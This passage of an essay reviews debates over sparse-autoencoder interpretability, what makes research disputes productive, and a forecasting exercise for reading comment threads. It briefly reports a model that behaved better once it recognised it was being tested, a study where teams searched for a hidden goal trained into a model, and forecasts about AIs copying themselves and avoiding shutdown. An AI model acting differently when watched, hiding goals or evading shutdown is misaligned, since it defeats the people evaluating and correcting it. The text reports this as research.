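Under the DeepMind post, one commenter argued that the experiment was unfair to SAEs because a linear probe is close to the ideal tool when researchers start with a human concept and a clean set of labelled examples. A probe built on an SAE's features is at a disadvantage because they contain less information than the activations they come from. The commenter also suggested that the model might have its own, slightly different concept, "schmarmful intent", which agrees with the human one 98 percent of the time. An SAE that found the model's concept would be working correctly but would still do worse on the test.

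The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign recruits have their own idea of honour. Understanding that idea helps the general predict what they will do, but doesn't help much if the general needs them to behave honourably in the ordinary sense. On this view, a better test would use SAEs to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse a request.

A commenter on the *Takeaways* post made a similar case, arguing that even a perfect SAE might lose. The model may not represent "the second sentence follows from the first" as a single direction, or may build it from a larger number of basic concepts than the probe is allowed to use. The study also read every task from the same layer, the one that was best on average for the ordinary probes. If a concept isn't clearly present at that layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak clues, which a probe limited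 to a few items can't do.

One person who replied to this commenter granted that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering concepts. But they had hoped SAEs would be more broadly useful, and said that a tool that captures the model's concepts but not the ones people need is much less useful in practice. They called the objection about the layer a "fair point" but doubted that it would make a big difference. In the marks from the diamond dispute, this objection counts as conceded. Anyone could test it by adding more layers to the quiver.

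The objection about information is weaker than it looks. Losing information can help a probe if what is lost is mostly accidental patterns, which is why SAEs were expected to do well on new kinds of data. The researchers also looked for conditions that would be hard on ordinary probes, such as having only two training examples to fit thousands of weights. But after seeing the results, Smith and colleagues came to doubt whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data. If it shouldn't, losing this test is much weaker evidence about how good current SAEs are.

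### Can better training fix the flaws?

Smith and colleagues admit it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that somebody will fix next year. They saw a hopeful sign in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a small dictionary of general concepts inside a larger one of specific concepts and suffer less from absorption. Google DeepMind now says on its page for the *Gemma Scope* tools that this kind of training helps its SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws.

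The record so far supports only modest hopes, because fixing one known problem evidently doesn't fix the others. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024, including Matryoshka, and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that wasn't statistically significant. Matryoshka was also one of the three types that recovered 7 to 9 percent of the artificial directions.

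Some results favour SAEs. One study found them better than other methods at spotting personal information in text, though they did worse when all of the text was in English. Another found that SAEs are good at steering a model's behaviour if researchers choose the right features. These results disprove the claim that SAEs always lose to baselines, but they don't show how often SAEs win.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

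Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the good and bad results come from different kinds of task. In the tasks with bad results, researchers already know the concept and want to act on it by detecting it, removing it or making the model talk about it. In the tasks with good results, they are trying to find the concept. For example, nobody knows in advance what makes a headline popular, so there is no known concept to train a probe on.

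Their best example is a method for suggesting hypotheses about text. Researchers train an SAE on headlines, pick out the features that predict how many readers click, and ask a language model to label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, and people rated them more helpful. The comparison had real baselines, so it is decent evidence.

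In another example, a model was given a line ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A close relative of the SAE showed that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. The discovery is striking, but it doesn't show that another method would have missed it.

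Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable SAE can still be useful here. If an item suggests that surprise makes headlines popular, anyone can label the headlines for surprise and check this without the SAE. A false lead wastes only the time spent checking it, whereas the same unreliability in a detector of harmful requests would cause errors for as long as the detector was in use.

However, the discovery defence doesn't support the boldest hope for SAEs, which is to establish that a model has no dangerous concept. An SAE that misses 91 percent of the concepts doesn't show which ones it missed, and a dangerous one could be among them. This matters little for the more modest use of suggesting hypotheses about headlines.

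Several commenters on the DeepMind post had already more or less accepted this. One compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. The commenter wrote that such methods work only some of the time, and that once a person has a hypothesis, a method that uses labels will probably do better. The same commenter wasn't sure that SAEs beat ways of getting hypotheses that take less effort, such as experimenting with prompts.

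Another reply is recognizably by Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, since it discusses his earlier project. Marks said he had always treated SAEs as "fancy clustering" and now saw that many people had hoped SAEs would produce a complete and accurate list of concepts. He thought those people should change their minds a lot.

Marks also described a use that fits neither of Peng and colleagues' two kinds. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on their gender. The researchers know that gender is the unwanted concept, but gender and profession go together in all of their data, so they can't train a probe for gender alone. They can still pick out the SAE's items that seem to be about gender and switch them off. Marks estimated that only about 35 percent of the value of interpretability lies in finding problems nobody expected, and that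 most of it lies in situations like this one. He admitted that deleting certain words had also worked well in his test case, so the task was easier than he had thought. Someone asked whether the situation would arise in practice, since people could put the same effort into collecting better data. That question is a good crux, because if better data is nearly always obtainable, this use for SAEs mostly disappears.

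### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

By the end of 2025, the argument had moved from SAEs to the purpose of interpretability. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted on 1 December, Nanda's team says it no longer aims to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now picks a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team limits this to about two weeks before looking for a task that would validate the findings.

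The post presents the team's own SAE work as a cautionary example. The team spent much of 2024 lowering reconstruction error without knowing what lower error was useful for, and learned far more once they tried tasks such as probing. They still call SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but think that building a dataset works better for researchers who already know what they want to study.

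Their main example comes from Anthropic, which found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's rate of misbehaviour in some tests had dropped to zero because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose again, to about 8 percent. They found the best direction by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, and SAEs didn't beat it. In 2024, Nanda's team would have predicted that SAEs would do better. The team notes that the subtraction itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour, though they doubt it.

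Four days later Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI who was speaking for himself, replied that ambitious interpretability was not dead. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues for trying to understand networks fully. He compares practical methods to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which reveals wrong assumptions all at once. He also thinks an alignment method is more likely to keep working on future AIs, or to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

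Gao agrees that a field needs feedback, but he wants a different kind. One of his tests replaces a model's activations with what the researchers' explanations predict and checks whether the model still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so he uses weaker tests for now. As evidence of progress, he compares his team's recent work with a 2022 study. The study needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour, which comes to over 1,500 channels. His team explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison somewhat favours the new work, because his team trained new models to be easy to understand, while the earlier study explained an existing one.

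Gao's main evidence comes from a technique other than SAEs, so the experiments on SAEs do little to refute him, though a reader could easily take him for a defender of SAEs. A commenter objected more directly that a person can't hold all the detail an AI has absorbed from the world, and that if Gao settles for partial answers, his programme is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. Another commenter worried about the pragmatic programme. If developers use an interpretability tool to select or train models, they will tend to get models that the tool can't read, and deeper understanding might be more robust to this.

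In a comment on the pragmatic post, a critic doubted that anyone could have said in advance what Newton's or Darwin's theories would be useful for. The objection is fair for basic science, but it applies less well to SAEs, because their supporters had said what SAEs would be useful for. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an 18 December response to both visions, argues that each gets something important right but misses something.

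### How laboratories use SAEs in 2026

Google DeepMind kept making SAEs after changing its priorities. In December 2025 it released a new set for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeats that it has deprioritized fundamental research on such tools, but says it hopes the community will find them useful. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, attribute the release to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study how models carry out complex behaviour.

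Anthropic now uses SAEs as one tool among several. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE items among the practical tools it tried while investigating the model's behaviour for its alignment assessment. It did the same two months later with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Mythos work, the SAE took its input from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and its items had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The living-room item is a reason to treat such labels as leads to follow up.

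These uses are only weak evidence that SAEs are good for exploring, because a laboratory that already has an SAE can look at it with little effort, and nobody has published what the same investigators would have found without one.

### What the experiments settled

Two claims are close to settled. The first is that people who know which concept they want to detect and have labelled examples should start with a linear probe, because the SAEs of 2024 and early 2025 gave no consistent advantage across more than a hundred tasks. The second is that good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right concepts. One clear counterexample would refute that inference, and there are several in the artificial data.

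The most ambitious hope for SAEs, a complete list of a model's true concepts, now looks doubtful. No experiment has shown it to be impossible, and Smith and colleagues aren't sure that such "true concepts" exist. But supporters now have to explain why a future SAE would find rare concepts when the current training method rewards finding them so little.

Whether SAEs are the best tool for discovery is still open, because most of the evidence consists of successes that people chose to report. A fair test would hide a flaw in a model, give some teams an SAE and others only simpler tools, allow every team the same number of hours, and compare how many in each group find the flaw. Kantamneni and Engels suggest a similar test, a benchmark that requires a lot of interpretability work in a short time. Marks and colleagues have already run a version in which teams searched for a hidden goal that other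 researchers had trained into a model. Google DeepMind praises that study but notes that the teams had a dataset containing some of the obviously suspicious training documents, so they could have done much of the task with a good search engine. A better version would withhold those documents, and anyone with a view on SAEs could write down beforehand which teams they expect to win.

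## What made exchanges productive or entrenched

It is tempting to call an exchange productive because it was enjoyable or because the right side seemed to win. A fairer comparison uses signs that two people with opposite views could both find in the record. An exchange is productive to the extent that it leaves behind any of these:

- Someone writes that they have dropped or revised a conclusion, a forecast or a plan.
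- An author claims less than before, or splits one claim into several.
- Someone points out an error, and either the person who made it or an independent check confirms it.
- The dispute leads someone to run a new experiment.
- A third party says they understand the question better.

It is entrenched to the extent that it shows any of these:

- People repeat an objection or a defence without new reasons.
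- Someone never answers a direct question about the main point.
- A year later the main question is still open, and the sides have no agreed way to settle it.

An exchange can show signs of being both productive and entrenched. A productive exchange can also end with someone persuaded of something false, and someone who is right should hold firm.

| | Counting argument | Reward | Diamond plan | SAEs |
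|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of mind | A reviewer cut a vote from +9 to +1 | None by Turner or Chan | None on whether the plan works | Google DeepMind's team changed its priorities |
| Narrower claim | In 2026, two opponents agreed that a count is only a starting point | Turner limited his claim to model-free methods | Turner added that he wasn't describing a pure maximizer | Some supporters now defend SAEs mainly for discovery |
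| Confirmed error | The essay counted functions instead of weights | Turner had misdescribed what an update reinforces | Turner had assumed perfect labels | Flawed data, and an unfair comparison with ordinary probes |
| New experiment | None on record | Tests of reward-seeking, not clearly prompted by the exchange | None on the plan itself | Many |
| Third party helped | The reviewer called a comment educational | A commenter said safety researchers had needed the explanation | No clear case | Marks learned what others had hoped for |
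| Repetition | Over the universal prior | Over who deserves credit | Over reflection | Little |
| Unanswered question | Hubinger stopped replying to one author | No clear case | Why the diamond shard would be outvoted | No clear case |
| Open a year later | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mainly for discovery |

The SAE exchange was the most productive and the diamond exchange the most entrenched, while the other two were mixed. The table covers only what people wrote in public, so it would miss private changes of mind.

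### Stating the other side's view

In the counting exchange, Hubinger and one of the essay's authors misunderstood each other's points about the universal prior, which fits the idea that exchanges stall because of misunderstanding.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study in which understanding each other's arguments wasn't enough to resolve a disagreement. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with unusually good records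 of predicting events. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant 31.

Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, but their forecasts hardly converged. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Some of that movement did not come from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public since the release of GPT-4.

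The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether people who misunderstood each other would have changed their views even less. The participants did learn a lot about where they disagreed, and a large part of the dispute was about timing. The medians were much closer for a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, at 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

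### Naming a single disputed step

In the counting exchange, the reviewer changed their vote after Byrnes answered one narrow question about what counting adds. In the diamond exchange, Wentworth and Turner also narrowed their disagreement to one question, how fast a slightly better shard gains influence, but then they moved on to other points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's results help explain why a named step can do little to narrow a disagreement. Participants looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By the participants' estimates, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

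An average can hide larger swings. In the institute's example, a concerned person puts the risk at 25 percent and the chance of some event at 20 percent. If the event happens, the risk estimate drops to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 percent. The weighted average is still the starting estimate (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). So the question matters to this person, but the most likely result is a small move away from the sceptics.

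The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group's main crux was progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were lethal technologies and demonstrations that AIs seek power. Settling one side's crux would often not have changed the other side's mind. Naming a step therefore helps most when both sides' conclusions depend on it, and the people arguing can check this by asking each other before they spend a week on it.

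### A test that both sides accept

Smith and colleagues picked a task on which they expected SAEs to do well, so they could not easily dismiss the poor result. They also reasoned that even a failure would be useful, because it would provide a test for future SAEs. But people can make some progress without a test, as in the counting exchange, where an argument led the reviewer to change their vote. In the reward exchange, the 2026 experiments tested only part of the disagreement.

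In psychology, some researchers arrange such tests deliberately through adversarial collaborations, in which opponents run a study together. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists the main steps: the opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the disagreement, gather that evidence together, and publish the results jointly, whoever turns out to be right. Researchers have done this since at least the 1980s. Its best-known champion, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, promoted it in *Adversarial Collaboration* as a replacement for the usual sequence of critique, reply and rejoinder, which most forum exchanges also follow.

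In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked all 87 participants in 18 adversarial collaborations how the projects had gone, and heard back from 29, who came from 13 of the projects. About 34 percent of the respondents said that somebody had updated their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer, often that each theory held under different conditions. Nobody said that the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough.

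Most respondents found these projects harder than ordinary ones, but 27 of the 29 would do another, nine of them with reservations. One found the usual format of article, comment and reply much more confrontational and less constructive than these projects. These results are probably too favorable, because every respondent came from a project that was finished or nearly so. Isch and colleagues also relied on what people said afterwards about their beliefs, instead of measuring them before and after.

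A more recent case ended in clearer agreement. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addressed a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. The two camps disagreed about whether the error grows when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. Language models extracted each camp's claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined. Two preregistered experiments found that the error does grow, and the camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged. The study didn't include a comparison collaboration without AI, so the result doesn't show that the language models helped.

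A test that everyone accepts can also leave each theory's central claims untested. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* comes from a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness. It warns that if every theory has to make a prediction about the same experiment, researchers may settle for an experiment that tests only a peripheral part of each theory. Some theories will also need extra assumptions to predict anything, and their supporters can blame those assumptions if the prediction fails. The dispute over whether linear probes are a fair rival to SAEs was partly about this problem.

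### Critics with a stake in the method

The most damaging criticism of SAEs came from people who had worked on them. Smith and colleagues wrote that they, like much of the field, had invested a lot of energy in the technique. That experience helped them give SAEs a fair chance, for instance by retraining them on chat data, and it gave readers little reason to suspect them of wanting the method to fail. The diamond exchange supports this by contrast, because Soares had no stake in shard theory and doubted that Turner was even working on the right problem.

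But Lawrence Chan had no stake in shard theory either, and he wrote the clearest summary of it and one of the better arguments against its claim about reward. A stake can also make people defensive. Everyone in a typical adversarial collaboration has a stake, and none of Isch and colleagues' respondents reported a defeat. The effect may depend on what the stake is in. The DeepMind team could keep using SAEs as a tool after losing their larger hope for them, but someone whose reputation depends on a theory may have no similar fallback.

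A critic can also take on a temporary stake in the theory they are criticising. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, propose that before objecting, a critic should write the strongest version of the theory and practise defending it, while its supporter corrects mistakes. They suggest trying out the defence in talks and conversations, where questions may reveal objections that neither had thought of. This is much more work for the critic than putting a one-paragraph summary at the top of a hostile post.

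### Tone

Turner's moderation warning in the diamond thread seems to have put off at least one critic. In the 2023 thread *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*, one person said they slightly dreaded the site and were nervous about saying so, and another complained that a growing number of senior users seemed impossible to convince of anything. Others disagreed, and one thought people undervalued the site's high standards of civility.

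Good manners aren't enough to make an exchange productive. Soares began by praising Turner's plan, but their exchange still stalled. The bad-tempered thread between Turner and Wentworth produced a more precise account of what they disagreed about.

Larger samples come from ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to any reply that changes their view. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, studied a collection of 3,051 posts and about 293,000 comments. They had a language model label replies for ten strategies, then estimated how well each strategy predicted a delta. In a logistic regression, a positive coefficient means that the strategy went with success:

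| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding or compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Using logic and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting or changing the subject | −0.48 |

On its own, a coefficient of 0.86 would multiply the odds of a delta by about 2.4. But in this model, each strategy's effect also depends on another language model's prediction of how likely a delta was, so 2.4 isn't a general estimate.

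This evidence doesn't show that researchers should stop challenging each other's assumptions. A critic who already half agrees has more to concede and is asking for a smaller change, so concessions may be correlated with success without causing it. A language model produced most of the labels, with little human checking. And deltas measure persuasion rather than the quality of the argument.

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study, compared pairs of similar replies to the same post. Very intense language was associated with failure, and links to evidence were associated with success. The finding about links makes the small negative figure for logic and evidence look less important. Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these patterns is causal.

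### Shared vocabulary

In the diamond exchange, Turner and a critic made progress once Turner separated two meanings of "needs more work". Isch and colleagues write that some scientific conflicts are illusions, because researchers use one word for different things or measure the same thing in different ways. But Nanda's team and Leo Gao use almost the same technical vocabulary and still disagree about what interpretability is for.

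On ChangeMyView, successful replies tended to use different words from the original post. Tan and colleagues found that this difference predicted success better than any other feature of language they examined. A reply with new words may raise a consideration that the poster hadn't thought of. Critics can do this and still share definitions with the poster, because two people can agree on what "reward" means while one of them brings up a subject the other hadn't mentioned. But the finding does suggest that adopting an opponent's jargon has limited value if the critic has nothing new to say.

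### The cost of replying

A good reply takes hours, and its author may get little for it. Turner burned out, and Belrose and Pope postponed part of their case. Some people reply only because they worry that onlookers will take silence for defeat. There is also pressure to comment quickly, because careful late comments can feel wasted. One LessWrong user found that comments on posts more than two weeks old often get no response.

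Private conversation can be faster than public comments. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, once moved a discussion with Turner from forum comments to private messages, and estimated that they reached the same understanding about five times faster than they would have in comments. He mostly credited the quick replies, but it also helped that he could make claims without justifying them and explain only the points they disagreed on. However, he doubted that even he would understand the messages two months later, so a newcomer would have learned little from them. He later posted a summary, which is probably the best compromise.

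Making exchanges easier doesn't guarantee progress. One of Belrose and Pope's critics had already talked to them and to Turner in private, without settling anything. The SAE researchers had to train models and collect data, which took far more effort than writing a comment, but they had a reason to do this because the results would help them decide what to work on next.

Long back-and-forths rarely change the original poster's mind on ChangeMyView. Tan and colleagues studied discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and counted how many times each challenger replied to the original poster in a back-and-forth. Of about 3,000 challengers who replied five times, one got a delta, which a poster awards for a changed view. None of the 129 who replied six or more times did. People who are easy to persuade drop out of the sample early, so these figures don't show that the later replies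 did harm. Still, anyone about to write a sixth reply should probably consider ending the exchange with a short list of what remains in dispute.

### Whether testable subjects explain the difference

One could argue that an exchange's productivity depends mostly on whether its question can be tested, and little on how the participants behave. People can test SAEs on a computer now, but nobody can yet check how a superintelligent AI would reflect on its love of diamonds. The SAE exchange was the most productive and the diamond exchange the most entrenched, as this explanation predicts. The Forecasting Research Institute's study also fits, because its participants behaved well but barely converged on a question about 2100. The sceptics in that study said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them, while theoretical arguments mostly didn't.

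Testability is probably the most important factor. It may also produce some of the good behaviour, since it is easier to name a disputed step and stay polite when a result is due next month. But researchers still have to choose which test to run. SAEs were just as testable in 2024, when Nanda's team was still concentrating on reconstruction error, as they were when the team finally compared them with linear probes.

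Theoretical disputes can also produce definite results if people agree in advance on what would count as one. In McQueen and Müller's procedure, the critic and the advocate first agree on what would answer the critic's concerns. The critic then raises objections, and the advocate tries to answer them using only what supporters of the theory have already published. This continues until at least one of two things happens:

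- The critic concedes that an objection fails, but only because of an argument that is new and not obvious.
- The advocate concedes that the theory needs a revision or an addition.

Neither person has to abandon their overall view, and theorists rarely do. If the advocate can easily answer every objection with familiar arguments, the collaboration has produced nothing worth publishing.

McQueen and Müller developed the procedure in two projects. In one, McQueen defended a proposal that links consciousness to the collapse of quantum states, and Müller questioned whether anyone could still test it in practice. With a neutral mediator, they built the smallest example they could and found that the proposal needed a surprisingly large number of extra terms. In the other, *Realism about the external world* (2026), McQueen criticized a theory of Müller's. Two projects by the people who designed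 the method are weak evidence that it works for others, but they show that a dispute can make progress without a decisive experiment.

Four exchanges are too few to show how much each cause matters, because irrelevant causes can match the outcomes by chance. Suppose two of the four exchanges were productive, and each of the seven causes was present in exactly two. There are six ways to choose two exchanges out of four, so an irrelevant cause has a one-in-six chance of being present in exactly the two productive ones. If all seven causes were irrelevant and independent of each other, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − (5/6)^7, or about 72 percent. Four exchanges can still be enough to refute a simple rule, such as "a polite exchange will be productive", because that takes only one counterexample.

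It is even harder to tell which causes mattered because they tend to occur together and the exchanges share participants. Turner was central to the reward and diamond exchanges and prominent in the counting one, so some of what they have in common may be due to him. A better study would draw a few hundred exchanges at random and have one group of readers score the causes and another score the outcomes, without seeing each other's scores.

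### Exchanges that help only their readers

An exchange can be worthwhile even if neither author changes their mind, because most of the people it affects read it without posting. The critic whose private talks had failed still wrote a public comment for those readers. Turner felt he wasn't getting shard theory across, but he later learned from LessWrong's review of 2022 posts that more people had appreciated his posts than he had realized. Another user offered to interview him and write the introduction he had never finished.

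Studies of persuasion mostly miss this effect. Onlookers on ChangeMyView can award deltas too, but Tan and colleagues counted only those from the original poster. Researchers could count onlookers' deltas separately to find out whether arguments that fail with the poster often succeed with the audience.

One person's change of mind can also influence others. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups considered it highly informative to know whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute's preferred explanation is that people would take such a change as a sign of important new information. If so, a public statement such as "I was wrong about this, and here is why" may be more useful to readers than another round of argument.

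But influence on readers isn't always good. One participant in the counting thread worried that many people were misreading Hubinger's arguments and making major life decisions because of them. The last productive sign in the list, a third party who reports understanding better, is also the weakest, because that reader may only have picked up the more confident side's mistakes.

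## A procedure for practising on an exchange

One way to avoid absorbing the more confident side's mistakes is to write down a judgment before reading the replies. The following routine does this in a little under three hours:

1. Read only the opening post (30 minutes).
2. Write its argument as numbered premises (20 minutes).
3. Write the strongest objection and name the premise it denies (15 minutes).
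4. Put probabilities on the replies, the concessions and the later results (15 minutes).
5. Read the replies in order of time (40 minutes).
6. Score the forecasts (10 minutes).
7. State each side's view in words that its holder would accept (15 minutes).
8. Draft the reply one would have posted (20 minutes).
9. Return when new evidence appears.

Chris Olah, who works on interpretability, writes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that testing a research idea often takes months, so researchers get feedback on their taste only a few times a year. He suggests exercises that give lower-quality feedback far more often. In one, researchers wait for somebody else to try an idea they once had, then compare the result with what they expected. Forecasting an exchange is similar, except that the idea is someone else's.

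### Before opening the comments

The reader first decides where to stop reading. For a theoretical post, they can usually stop at the comments. An experimental post also contains its own results, often at the top. The title of the post by Smith and colleagues, for example, starts with "Negative Results". To forecast those results, the reader needs a helper to copy out the motivation and method without the title or summary. The reader should also skip anything the author marked as a later edit, because it may concede a point from the comments, as Turner's note about model-free methods did. If the reader's notes mention an objection that only a commenter raised, they have read too far.

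Four to six premises are enough for most posts. The case for the SAE experiment could look like this:

1. If SAEs will eventually help with very hard problems, they should already help with some task that other methods can't easily do.
2. Detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar data is a task where SAEs should have an advantage.
3. (Added) The SAEs in the test are about as good as SAEs currently get.
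4. So, if they lose to a linear probe, SAEs are less promising than people hoped.

A quick check is to cross out each premise in turn. If the conclusion follows just as well without it, the premise is unnecessary. The conclusion of a poor list also tends to contain an important word, such as "promising", that the reader can't trace to any premise.

It's better to object to a premise the argument can't do without than to the one that looks easiest to attack. Someone who denies premise 3 is asking for another experiment with better SAEs, while someone who denies premise 2 thinks this kind of experiment could not have answered the question. Both objections are reasonable, but they lead to different forecasts of how the authors will respond.

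A poor objection is often one that the post already answers. Smith and colleagues also described a new training penalty on SAE items that are active too often. One commenter complained that the penalty had no principled basis, then added an edit admitting that the post had covered the point. The commenter had skipped a passage headed "Conclusions", thinking it concluded the whole post. An objection is also likely to be poor if it would fit any post on the site, as "this needs more evidence" would.

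### Choosing what to forecast

The reader now writes four to ten forecasts, including at least one about the replies, one about concessions and one about later results. *16 types of useful predictions* distinguishes calibration, which means that events someone calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, from accuracy, which means being right more often. The reader can practise calibration on almost any questions, but needs questions about interpretability research to get better at judging it.

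Each question needs a yes-or-no answer that a stranger could look up. "The authors will engage with their critics" is too vague, because a one-line reply might or might not count. "A critic will accept part of an author's answer" is better, and it would have come true in the comments on the SAE post. The commenter who disliked the training penalty agreed with one of the authors that an improvised training method is fine if the tests measure what people care about, but doubted that the usual interpretability scores measure that.

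One forecast should always be about the reader's own blind spots, for example that the thread's most serious objection will be one they didn't write down. In *My research process* (2025), Neel Nanda advises researchers trying to explain a result to put most of their probability on "something I haven't thought of yet". A newcomer to a subject should probably put at least that much probability on having missed the most serious objection.

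If every forecast is between 40 and 60 percent, the reader has avoided being wrong by not committing to anything. If most are above 90 percent, the reader is probably overconfident. *Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning, and cope* describes a planning exercise in which young, smart people said they were 90 percent sure of a plan, which then failed. One participant lowered their confidence to 60 percent after being wrong once or twice.

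Writing the numbers down matters because people tend to remember their earlier estimates as better than they were. An article from The Conversation (2019) argues that treating prior beliefs more systematically could greatly improve how people interpret research results, and the same should apply to reading a comment thread.

### Reading the replies and writing back

In a short thread, the reader can read every comment from oldest to newest. In a thread of 200 comments, it makes sense to follow only the branches where the author took part, pausing to predict each of the author's replies before reading it. The reader then marks each objection as answered, conceded, talked past or dropped, as in the diamond dispute. If the notes mostly record who sounded more confident, the reader has been paying attention to who was winning instead of to the arguments, and should go back to the premises.

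The summary of each side should be two or three sentences long. The reader can check it against what that person wrote later in the thread, or show it to somebody who holds the view. A summary is usually hostile if it uses words like "merely" and "ignores", or if it states a stronger conclusion than the person did. For example, Smith and colleagues expressly denied believing that "SAEs are useless". Olah recommends doing the same for a rival school of research, by stating the strongest version of its view and then explaining why one agrees or disagrees.

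The draft reply should make one point, name the premise it concerns and say what answer would change the writer's mind. Comparing it with the replies people posted is often humbling, because somebody has usually made the point better. If nobody has, the draft may be worth posting. A draft can also seem clear only to its author. One LessWrong user dictated two-thirds of a long series of posts, had an AI model tidy the transcripts and was happy with the result. On rereading, the user found that the posts would have made sense to their own past self of three months earlier but to hardly anyone else, and replaced nearly every sentence.

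In step 9, the reader sets a calendar reminder to revisit the judgment, for example in the winter when the post comes up for LessWrong's annual Review. The reader adds any new evidence below the old judgment, with its own date, and leaves the old judgment unchanged because it is the only record of what they thought before the evidence arrived.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

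score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a fully confident but wrong one scores 1. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) puts a minus sign in front of the score so that higher is better, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same.

Readers get the best (lowest) expected score by writing the probability they actually believe. Suppose a reader believes that an event has a 70 percent chance. If they write 0.7, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they exaggerate and write 1, it is 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, and if they play safe and write 0.5, they score 0.25 whatever happens.

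Here are four invented forecasts by someone who has read only the motivation and method of the SAE post:

| Forecast | Probability | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probes with about 20 items will fit the training set | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| SAE probes will beat linear probes on the new kind of data | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| Finetuning on chat data will close part of the gap to linear probes | 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 |
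| The team will abandon SAEs entirely | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |

The total is 0.94 and the mean is 0.235, slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50 percent every time.

The wording affects how easy the forecasts are to score. Finetuning closed about half of the gap, so "at least half" would have been disputable, while "part of the gap" is so easy to satisfy that a forecast of 0.5 was too cautious. The last question would also be unclear without the word "entirely", because the team reduced its work on SAEs but didn't abandon them.

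More than half of the total comes from the second forecast, and the reader has most to learn from it. The authors had made the same wrong prediction, so the mistake was reasonable, but the reader should still find the premise behind it and ask where else they have relied on that premise.

### Why four forecasts prove nothing

If the reader had written 0.75 instead of 0.7 for the second forecast, the mean would have been about 0.253, worse than answering 50 percent every time. The reader's lead over that baseline is not evidence of skill, because rounding one forecast differently would have reversed it.

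Luck alone could easily have produced the result. If coin tosses had decided the four outcomes, the reader's forecasts would still have had a 37.5 percent chance of beating 0.25. The third forecast scores 0.25 either way, and the reader's forecasts beat 0.25 in three of the eight equally likely combinations of the other three outcomes.

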